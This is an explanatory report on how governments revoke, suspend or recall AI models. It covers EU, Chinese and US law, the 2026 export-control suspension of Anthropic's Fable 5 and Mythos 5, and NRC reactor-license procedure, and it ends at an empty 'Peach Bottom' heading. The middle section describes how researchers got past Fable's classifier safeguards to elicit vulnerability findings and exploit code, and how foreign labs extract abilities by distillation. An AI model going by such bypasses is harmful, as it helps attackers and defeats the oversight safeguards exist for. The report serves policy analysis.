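# Revoking and Suspending AI Licenses and Recalling Deployed Models

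## What it means to revoke an AI license, and who can do it now

A license is official permission that someone needs to lawfully develop, deploy or distribute something, and revoking it means withdrawing that permission permanently. Governments have long revoked the licenses of reactor operators and drug companies. Doing the same for advanced AI is newer and harder, because a model is a set of files, and people who already have copies can keep running them after the developer loses the right to supply it. As of December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union requires a license to release a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models), so officials there have no license to revoke. They have other powers to stop a model, but those powers reach only some copies.

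### Weights and the three ways a model reaches users

The AI model that a government has to control is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until they turn inputs into useful outputs. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), one of two pending U.S. House bills on stopping dangerous models, similarly defines a weight as a numerical parameter, adjusted through training, that helps determine how input becomes output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, which engineers call inference, without anything more from the company that trained it.

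Most people who use AI use a hosted model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, and never hold a copy of it. They type into an app, or their software sends requests through a programming interface, and servers controlled by the developer or a cloud company send back the answers. The operator can cut off one account, one country or everybody.

Some customers want to run the model on their own machines so that their data never leaves their network. The developer supplies them with a copy of the weights under contract. It knows who has these copies, but to stop one it needs either the customer's cooperation or a disabling mechanism that it built in beforehand. A remote command can't reach a machine with no internet connection.

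Open download is the least restrictive way to release a model. The developer posts the weights and anyone can download them, as with many models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Nobody keeps a reliable list of who has an open-weight model. People repost the files on other sites, compress them to run on cheaper hardware, and train them further to make derived models with new names.

The same model can be available in several ways at once, since cloud companies also host open-weight models. A developer can also lose control of a hosted model if someone steals its weights, because the thief then has a working copy that the developer cannot switch off. This is one reason the FRONTIER Act would require developers to report stolen weights as a "critical safety incident".

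### Six measures and the copies they reach

People often use the words for stopping a model interchangeably. They differ in how long the stop lasts and in which copies it touches.

| Measure | What it does | Hosted model | Copies installed with customers | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Stops some or all uses for a time | Works once the operator cuts access | Works if customers comply or the developer can disable copies | Can halt new downloads from the developer; existing copies still run |
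| Revocation | Ends the permission for good | The operator must close the service | Ends lawful supply; any duty on customers depends on the license's terms | Ends lawful supply; existing copies still run |
| Withdrawal | Stops further supply | Closes the service to new customers, or to all | No new copies; old ones stay in use | The official link goes dead; reposted copies remain |
| Recall | Retrieves or disables copies that users have | Little to do, since users hold no copies | Customers erase or return copies, or the developer disables them | Reaches only those who choose to comply |
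| Rollback | Puts an earlier version back in place | The operator redirects requests | Each customer must reinstall | Each user decides |
| Deletion | Destroys weights, training data or both | Removes the operator's copies, including backups if the order covers them | Needs a separate erasure at every site | Cannot reach copies that nobody can trace |

Revocation differs from the other measures because it changes a legal status and does not itself affect any copy of the model. To stop the model from running, a regulator must also order one of the other measures or rely on the developer to carry one out.

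Shutting a model down is also different from deleting it. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the second pending bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to stop inference, end user access or shut a system down. The company would then have to preserve the weights and the system's operating records, so investigators could examine the model and it could later be restored. Regulators writing the bill's rules would also have to consider requiring companies to be able to move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version.

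Article 3 of the AI Act, the EU's main AI statute, defines two of the six. Withdrawal is any measure that aims to prevent an AI system in the supply chain from becoming available on the market. Recall is any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use, once deployers (the organizations that use it) have access to it. Both definitions depend on a measure's aim, so a recall that retrieves one copy in ten is still legally a recall. The EU definition of recall is wider than the one in the table because disabling a system is enough, so a company that switches off its own servers could be carrying out a recall even if no user ever had a copy to return.

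Article 3 defines withdrawal and recall for AI *systems*, but Article 93, which covers general-purpose AI, applies the same words to *models*. Under the Act, a model is a component that becomes a system when somebody adds further parts, such as a user interface. The mismatch hardly matters when the developer hosts the model itself, but it matters a good deal once other firms have built the model into their own products. Recalling the model could then mean that the developer disables only its own copies, or that every product containing the model must be taken out of service. The Article 3 definitions do not specify which, and a request under Article 93 goes to the provider, which may have no control over those products.

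### The European Union and China

Even so, Article 93 is an explicit power to recall a frontier model, and it has applied since August 2, 2026. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request that a provider restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. Although this is worded as a request, the Commission can also fine providers up to 3% of global annual turnover. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, Commission officials described informal technical dialogues with companies as their first choice, with formal powers reserved for cases where dialogue is not enough.

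Under the EU rules, a provider has to notify the Commission once it knows that a model in development will rank among the most advanced, and it has to assess and reduce the risks. This is not licensing, because the provider does not have to wait for approval. The EU power resembles product safety regulation, under which anyone may sell a consumer product until an authority intervenes.

China comes closer to having an AI license. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a company whose service can shape public opinion or mobilize people to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. This is officially a filing, but in practice officials examine the service before accepting it, so for a public chatbot the acceptance works much like a permit, and canceling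 it would be much like revoking one. The requirement applies only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so it doesn't cover a company that only develops a model or uses one internally. Canceling a filing would close the service but would not remove any model weights that people had already downloaded.

### The United States: no license, but a way to say no

No US statute requires a license to train or release a frontier model. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum the Institute for Law & AI wrote before the current administration, surveyed the statutes a president might use to oversee these models. It concluded that a full licensing system would almost certainly need new legislation.

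President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, which the Federal Register printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), did not create an AI license. Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary framework for government access. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and could work with officials on choosing those partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

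Sources disagree on how voluntary the order is. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it "voluntary in form" but includes "mandatory implications" in its title. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the order as voluntary and raises the opposite concern, that major developers might decline to take part and leave gaps in coverage.

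The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the fullest case that the United States now has *de facto* licensing, meaning that the government can in practice block a release though no statute requires a license. Adam Conner, a vice president at the liberal think tank, concedes in it that no single step creates such a system and bases his argument on the sequence of events. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which took them away from the public. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI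 to release the model broadly. In early August, the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework and declined to publish it.

The OpenAI episode is the best evidence here, because the company itself said it had changed its plans at the government's request. Conner's explanation for why OpenAI agreed is weaker. He is certain that the company took note of what had happened to Anthropic, which is plausible, but he cites no document or insider to show that fear drove the decision. OpenAI's agreement also does not show what would happen to a developer that refused.

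Conner goes too far in calling the export controls a "stark contradiction" of the June order. Section 3(c) limits only what section 3 itself authorizes. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal authority and provides that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government. So the Commerce Department could use export law without breaching the order, and a developer could not sue under section 3(c). This arguably strengthens Conner's larger point, because the promise of no licensing gives companies very little protection.

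The framework's secrecy, at least, is hard to dispute. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published on the legal site Lawfare on October 13, said that the framework was still unreleased and that it was unclear which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The two articles share an author, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Under an ordinary licensing law, a company can read the conditions on which it might lose its license, but a developer without access to the framework cannot look up what the government expects of it.

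Export control does involve licenses, though of a different sort. The Institute for Law & AI explained that the Commerce Department keeps a list of items that companies may not export without a license, either at all or to certain countries. The regulations define "export" broadly enough to include showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States. The department can also write to a single company to require a license for a particular activity. A developer can therefore suddenly need a license for a model already on the market, which has nearly the same effect as revocation even though the developer had no license to revoke.

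The same rules generally do not cover software that its maker has published without restrictions on further distribution. Export controls can therefore stop a hosted model or a private sale of weights, but they are of little use against a model whose weights are already public.

### The two bills in Congress

Two House bills introduced on July 23, 2026, would give federal officials express power to stop a model. Neither is law, and neither would create a license for models.

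The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA), would require large developers to register with a new official in the Commerce Department, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The only licenses officials could revoke under the bill are those of independent verification organizations, the outside bodies that would assess the very largest developers. The Secretary of Commerce could also issue temporary emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use. These orders would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Federal officials could then no longer use export controls for that purpose, though they could presumably still use them for other reasons.

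The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, from Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is narrower. It applies to companies that offer a system through a hosted service or something similar and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. That leaves out developers that only post weights for download. But the Department of Homeland Security would have to revise the definitions every year, taking into account how developers make their weights available, so the coverage could widen.

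Both bills are still in committee. LegiScan's tracking record, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), showed no action on H.R. 9925 as of September except its referral to the Energy and Commerce and Science committees on the day it was introduced. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that Trahan had released a revised summary on November 19, with a changed section on state laws, but no new bill text. H.R. 9917 was in the Homeland Security Committee.

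Lieu wants his bill passed before this Congress ends in early January, when unpassed bills lapse. If that fails, he will be in a stronger position next year, because House Democrats elected him caucus chair on November 18 and will control the chamber. The Senate looks slower. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported in mid-September that Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was about to introduce a kill switch bill, and that there was no timetable for a vote on it or two other Senate AI bills.

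## The 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the U.S. government forced a frontier model off the market for the first time. The Commerce Department imposed export controls in a letter to Anthropic alone and withdrew them 18 days later. The government and Anthropic still disagree about how serious the danger was and about what they said to each other before the letter went out.

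### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both hosted models, on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted members of Project Glasswing, a program in which selected organizations use Anthropic's strongest models to find and fix software flaws.

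Fable's safeguards relied heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange for dangerous requests. When a classifier flagged a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that this happened in under 5% of sessions. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. It can be narrow, unlocking something specific, or universal, unlocking a wide range of forbidden behavior. More than 1,000 hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak, but Anthropic said at launch that it probably could not make any model immune to jailbreaks.

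Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* on June 10 that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a frontier model that failed safety tests. He compared such models to airplanes. He wanted the government to use this power only after an outside assessment, and only for dangers involving hacking, biological weapons, loss of control of AI or automated AI research. He also wanted protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

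By then researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were testing Fable, and they found a way around its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from interviews with people on several sides. Amazon told Anthropic what its researchers had found. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, adding that the hacking abilities of every frontier model worried him.

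Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. At 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source. Anthropic left them up. A letter from the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Fable's users had lost access by about 10 p.m., three days after the model's launch.

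### The letter and why it stopped everyone

*Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times, quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that, until further notice, it needed an individual license before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic failed to comply.

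Export lawyers call this kind of single-company order an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, can send one without the public comment that often precedes a general rule, and the letter takes effect immediately. BIS had used such letters before, including to stop Nvidia from selling certain chips to China.

Blocking the models took fewer sign-offs than a license to supply them would have. S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review ordinary license applications.

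The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Americans lost access too. Export rules also cover "deemed exports" to foreign nationals inside the United States, meaning anyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident. That included many of Anthropic's own engineers. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time and no grace period to build one, so the only way it saw to comply that evening was to switch the models off for everyone.

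Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that the government wanted Fable gone for everyone and knew that Anthropic could comply only by shutting it down. The sequence of events fits that argument, because officials first asked Anthropic to pull the model altogether and turned to export law when it didn't. However, no published document shows that Lutnick intended a worldwide shutdown.

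HSF Kramer (2026) noted that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. With that information, the company might be able to respond to a second order of this kind by cutting off foreigners while still serving Americans.

### Whether remote use is an export

The Commerce Department had authority over ordinary users only if letting someone use a model counts as exporting something. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things the government might be controlling: the weights, the model's answers and access to the running model.

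Model weights fit export law best, since a company can send them abroad as it would a blueprint. But users of a hosted model never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the problem.

Export rules could more plausibly cover the models' answers. The rules define "technology" to include information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so instructions for building a controlled hacking tool might qualify, whether a person or a model wrote them. But Lutnick's letter named the models, not any category of answer. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter also didn't identify any controlled item that the models were needed to build or use.

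The remaining possible export was access to the model, and treating access as an export contradicted Commerce's own past advice. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on its website in June, BIS had told companies that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also cites a 2016 rule under which potential access to technology alone is not a "release" of it. A Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights, architecture or code.

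Commerce's best reply is probably distillation, which means asking a model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. If enough access lets a foreign lab copy the model's abilities, access starts to look like a transfer of technology. The Harvard essay counters that engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules expressly exclude finished programs from deemed exports. This is a good point but not decisive, because Anthropic itself has warned that DeepSeek and other foreign labs have extracted abilities from its models through distillation. Even so, the distillation argument supports a limit on mass querying much better than it supports barring a Canadian from asking even one question.

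On January 12, 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items (Latham & Watkins, 2026). The bill was still pending when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Mayer Brown took it as a sign that BIS lacked this power. The bill is some evidence of that, but only one chamber had passed it, and legislators also pass bills to confirm powers that an agency may already have.

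The order's breadth is harder to defend. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited lets BIS require a license where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but Lutnick applied it to all foreigners. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn, cited an export control expert who said Commerce had never used that power before. Rozenshtein thought Commerce would have to justify a blanket ban as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to keep dangerous abilities from the wrong people. The legal question then depends heavily on the disputed facts.

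Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", and the published arguments mostly support Bullock's view. But Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23, a week before Commerce withdrew the controls. Federal law also leaves courts little room to review export orders.

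### Two accounts of the bypass

Both sides agree that Amazon's researchers got past one of Fable's safeguards, but they disagree about how much that mattered. According to Anthropic, after the bypass the model identified a number of software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

David Sacks, a former White House AI czar who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the fullest public version of the government's case in a June 13 post, quoted in New Kerala's *US Export Controls on Anthropic's AI Models Tied to Safety Fix* (2026). He wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" had found the jailbreak, and that the administration asked Amodei to fix it or take the model down, but "Dario refused". Sacks noted that Anthropic had itself promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon in need of regulation, and argued that a bypass that made such a weapon usable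 had to be serious. He said the government had acted "reluctantly" and that Fable could return once Anthropic dealt with the problem.

Sacks presented his account as second-hand. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reproduced the opening of his post, in which he describes conversations with people inside and outside government and sets out "what I believe to be true". Officials anonymously backed up parts of his account. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), a Politico article, described senior officials spending a frantic day trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. One White House official told Cai and Haslett that the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof".

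Anthropic replied on June 12 that the jailbreak was narrow, that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even the lightweight Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

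If those results are right, the outputs in Amazon's report did not justify an emergency order, because anyone could have got them elsewhere. But Amazon's examples don't show everything the bypass could unlock, and the government may have feared that it could unlock much more. Anthropic says the bypass exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it had a large financial interest in that conclusion.

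Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her, and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking officials to lift the restrictions. It is unclear how many of them had seen the report, so their support is weaker evidence about the bypass than Moussouris's assessment.

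The dispute over whether Amodei "refused" is partly about wording. According to Cai and Haslett's sources, Amodei asked for more time and information and made no commitment to pull the model, and Bessent said this was a "bad decision". Officials could fairly describe that response as a refusal, and Anthropic as a request to see the evidence. The accounts of timing are harder to reconcile. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company, whereas Anthropic's side described a sudden 90-minute deadline with no details of the threat. Anthropic and the government then took more than two weeks to agree on a fix, so switching the model off, rather than fixing it, was the company's only realistic option in the 90 minutes it had that Friday afternoon.

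The two sides also disagree about what the government knew beforehand. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that officials had explicitly approved Fable's release. Two days earlier, a source close to the company had made a weaker claim to Axios, that Anthropic had notified the government several times and the government had not objected.

A jailbreak of Fable also does not explain why Lutnick's letter covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic had deliberately given, with fewer safeguards, to vetted organizations. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cited a person familiar with the matter who said that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic responded that officials had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan, drawing on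 the Washington Post, added that the administration had approved 111 organizations for Mythos, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

This history fits the risk that Lutnick named in the letter, diversion to foreign military intelligence, better than the jailbreak does. It suggests that Amazon's report may have set off a decision that some officials already wanted. Others suspected that the order was revenge for Anthropic's earlier fight with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Sacks denied this, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the denial less convincing by publicly celebrating the order.

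### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on Monday, June 15, but the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. The first concession came on June 26, when Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to go to organizations on a list attached to a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list covered more than 100 U.S. companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

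The letter also exempted the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. Without that exemption, a bank on the list would have had to check the nationality of everyone who used the model. Fable 5 stayed under the controls, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the June 12 controls entirely. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports the terms from a letter that Reuters had seen. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones, and to report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic did not keep its commitments.

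Fable 5 became available again worldwide on July 1, but Mythos 5 returned more slowly. On June 30, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over access for its other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones, although they no longer needed a license.

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, trained to block the behavior in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it stops that technique in over 99% of cases, but this figure does not measure resistance to jailbreaks in general. Even with a 1% failure rate, a person who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says that what does get through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and it also looks for patterns of misuse afterward. The new classifier also flags ordinary programmers' harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

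Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, share significant jailbreaks quickly, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for how bad a jailbreak is. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. By Anthropic's own tests, the Amazon bypass would score low on the first of these. There was no agreed scale in June, and the government might well have scored the bypass differently.

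### What the suspension achieved

The order worked as a way to stop a hosted model. Fable was off less than five hours after the letter arrived. The government also gained a tighter safeguard, a say in future releases, and a credible threat. When a congressman asked in July how officials could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary framework, Kessler answered that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal".

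The order did much less about the abilities that had alarmed officials. It left GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 available, and Commerce has no control over a Chinese developer's own service. It couldn't take back what users had already obtained from Fable in three days. If a China-linked group did copy some of Mythos's abilities through distillation, switching off the original would not have affected the copy. Meanwhile, the organizations using Mythos to repair their own software lost access to it for at least two weeks.

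One official gave a different justification for the shutdown, saying in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. On that view, the suspension was meant to give defenders time, and the jailbreak hardly mattered. No public information shows whether agencies used the time to fix anything important or how many attacks, if any, the pause prevented.

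The government's own assessment of Fable would answer some of this. Kessler told the House committee that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Commerce's AI testing group, does such work. According to Anthropic, researchers from the center tested Fable's old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, Lutnick treated as inadequate safeguards that his department's own testers thought highly of. The center may still have judged the remaining risk too high, or the decisive evidence may have come from the NSA.

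On June 18, four House members sent Lutnick twelve questions in Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence Commerce had, whether it had tested rival models against the same standard, and who could decide to restore access and by what criteria. Five weeks later, two of the four, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, introduced their own bills on stopping dangerous models. The question about criteria was still unanswered when the controls ended. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Another developer in Anthropic's position would therefore not know whether to start by improving its classifier or by cutting its customer list.

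## How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission suspends and revokes licenses

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors, follows published rules on when it may close a plant and how the owner can object. It has kept several plants shut for years at a time, but it has probably never revoked a power reactor's operating license.

### Grounds for losing a license

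Section 186 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, now in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* title, lets the NRC revoke a license if the company made a material false statement to get it, fails to build or run the plant as the license requires, or violates the Act or NRC regulations.

The NRC may also revoke a license if it learns of conditions that would have justified refusing the license in the first place. A company could lose its license even if it followed every rule, because engineers discovered that the plant was more dangerous than anyone had known. An AI licensing law would probably need a similar provision, since people often find out what a model can do only after its release.

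The NRC's *§ 50.100 Revocation, suspension, modification of licenses, permits, and approvals for cause* applies much the same grounds to all three measures in its title, and adds disobeying a Commission order as a ground. The same facts could therefore justify anything from a new license condition to permanent closure. The regulation contains no test for choosing among the three, which leaves the Commission a lot of discretion.

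### Orders and how to fight them

The Code of Federal Regulations sets out the procedure in *§ 2.202 Orders*. The NRC serves the company with an order that states the alleged violations, hazardous conditions or other facts, and the proposed action. The company normally has 20 days to answer under oath, admitting or denying each allegation, and it can demand a hearing.

Usually the company can have its hearing before the order takes effect. But the Commission can make an order effective immediately if it states its reasons and finds that public health, safety or interest requires this, or that a violation was willful.

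The company can then ask the NRC's presiding officer, who acts as the judge, to set aside the order's immediate effect, arguing that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". The NRC's staff must respond within five days. The company must present its evidence first, without subpoenas or discovery, but the staff carry the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports both the order and the need for it to take effect immediately. The presiding officer cannot pause the order while considering the request, and a ruling for the company has no effect until the commissioners act on it, so the plant stays shut until then.

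An immediate order can do a lot of damage before anyone decides whether it was right. The NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015), the rule that clarified these burdens of proof, describes a January 2006 order that barred David Geisen, a former employee of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, from the nuclear industry for five years. A criminal prosecution delayed the hearing, and by the time an NRC licensing board overturned the ban in 2009, Geisen had served more than three years of it.

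If Lutnick had needed to follow these rules in June 2026, the letter to Anthropic would have had to state the facts behind it, and Anthropic could have forced officials to defend their evidence within days. But Fable would still have gone offline that evening, because the NRC's procedure gives a company no right to keep operating while it contests the evidence.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 2.206 Requests for action under this subpart* also allows any person to petition the NRC to suspend or revoke a license. The director of the responsible office must either open a proceeding or explain the refusal in writing "within a reasonable time". The commissioners can review a refusal on their own initiative, normally within 25 days, but they do not accept requests for review.

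Outsiders have much more influence once the agency has opened a case. Under Section 189 of the Act, anyone whose interests may be affected by a suspension or revocation is entitled to request a hearing and take part. A neighbor who thinks a plant is dangerous can't compel the NRC to act but may be able to delay the plant's reopening.

### Taking the fuel or running the plant

The Atomic Energy Act also gives the Commission two powers that have no counterpart in AI law. After revoking a license, the Commission may immediately take back all the licensee's "special nuclear material", chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, including reactor fuel. In cases extremely important to national security or public safety, it may take back the material, or enter the plant and run it, before going through the usual administrative procedures.

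The Act uses the word "retaking" because in 1954 the federal government owned all of the material, and companies only held it under license. Congress did not allow private ownership until 1964. Government ownership may explain why section 186 provides for "just compensation" for the use of the plant but does not mention any for the fuel. Under section 108, which applies when Congress declares war or a national emergency, the government also pays for damages that result from recapturing material. Neither section provides compensation for the loss of the license itself, though an owner might still have a constitutional claim for its property.

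Under Section 188, the Commission can take possession of a plant whose license it has revoked and keep it running if "public convenience and necessity" requires it. The Commission first has to consult the state or federal regulator with jurisdiction. It can then operate the plant for as long as it thinks necessary, or until a new license takes effect. The government owes the owner just compensation for using the plant, and the owner can request a hearing on the payment.

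Under the NRC's *§ 50.102 Commission order for operation after revocation*, the NRC judges whether the public needs a plant to keep operating after its license is revoked, and the Department of Energy judges whether its own production program needs it to. The NRC does not appear to have ordered a commercial power plant to operate after revocation.

Without something like Section 188, a regulator may have to leave an unfit company in charge because too many people depend on its plant for electricity. For AI, the equivalent would be a government agency taking over a developer's servers and running the model for hospitals or other users who could not switch quickly. The agency would need people who understood the system, and at first most of them would presumably be the developer's own staff. An agency taking over a reactor would probably also rely on the owner's staff at first.

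Seizing a model's weights would achieve much less than seizing a reactor's fuel. A reactor can't run without fuel, and its owner can't copy a fuel rod. An agency that seized a developer's copy of the weights would stop the model only if no other copy existed.

### Three Mile Island Unit 1

On March 28, 1979, Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania suffered a partial meltdown. Unit 1 was undamaged and already shut down for refueling. On July 2, the Commission ordered Unit 1 to stay shut down, effective immediately, because the Commission lacked "reasonable assurance" that the owner, Metropolitan Edison, could run it safely.

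*TMI-1 Order* (Bickwit, 1979), a draft of the follow-up order that the NRC's general counsel circulated in August, lists the agency's doubts. Reactors of this Babcock & Wilcox design were unusually sensitive to disturbances in the system that carries heat away from the reactor, which put a heavy burden on operators when something went wrong. At the site itself, the emergency plans were inadequate, and cleaning up Unit 2 was straining Metropolitan Edison's managers and might interfere with Unit 1. Before restarting Unit 1, the company would have to improve the backup water supply, retrain and re-examine every operator, and show that it had the management and money to run one reactor while cleaning up the other.

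Bickwit's draft gave the Commission 25 days to decide whether to lift the immediate shutdown after the licensing board approved a restart and NRC staff certified the short-term fixes. The whole process took almost six years. According to the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (1985), the board held more than 155 days of hearings with 13 parties. It reopened the record after the NRC began investigating operators for cheating on their license exams. Investigators also looked into claims that plant staff had falsified leak measurements at Unit 2 before the accident, and that case ended in a criminal conviction for Metropolitan Edison.

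The Commission lifted the shutdown on May 29, 1985, with two questions about management still pending. It reasoned that the law requires an agency to end an immediately effective shutdown once it has adequately resolved the concerns that led to it. An agency therefore cannot use an emergency suspension to keep a plant closed just because hearings on other complaints about the owner are unfinished.

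Opponents, including the state of Pennsylvania, went to court to seek more hearings. That September, the Los Angeles Times' *Power Plant Restart OKd* reported that a federal appeals court had refused, by 10 votes to 2, to hear their appeal but had kept the plant closed for a few more days so they could go to the Supreme Court. Unit 1 restarted in early October 1985, six years and three months after the order.

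The NRC has since tried to speed up its hearings. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) describes an October rule meant to limit most contested hearings to about a year. The rule covers hearings on license applications, so it may not help the owner of a suspended plant.

### Peach Bottom

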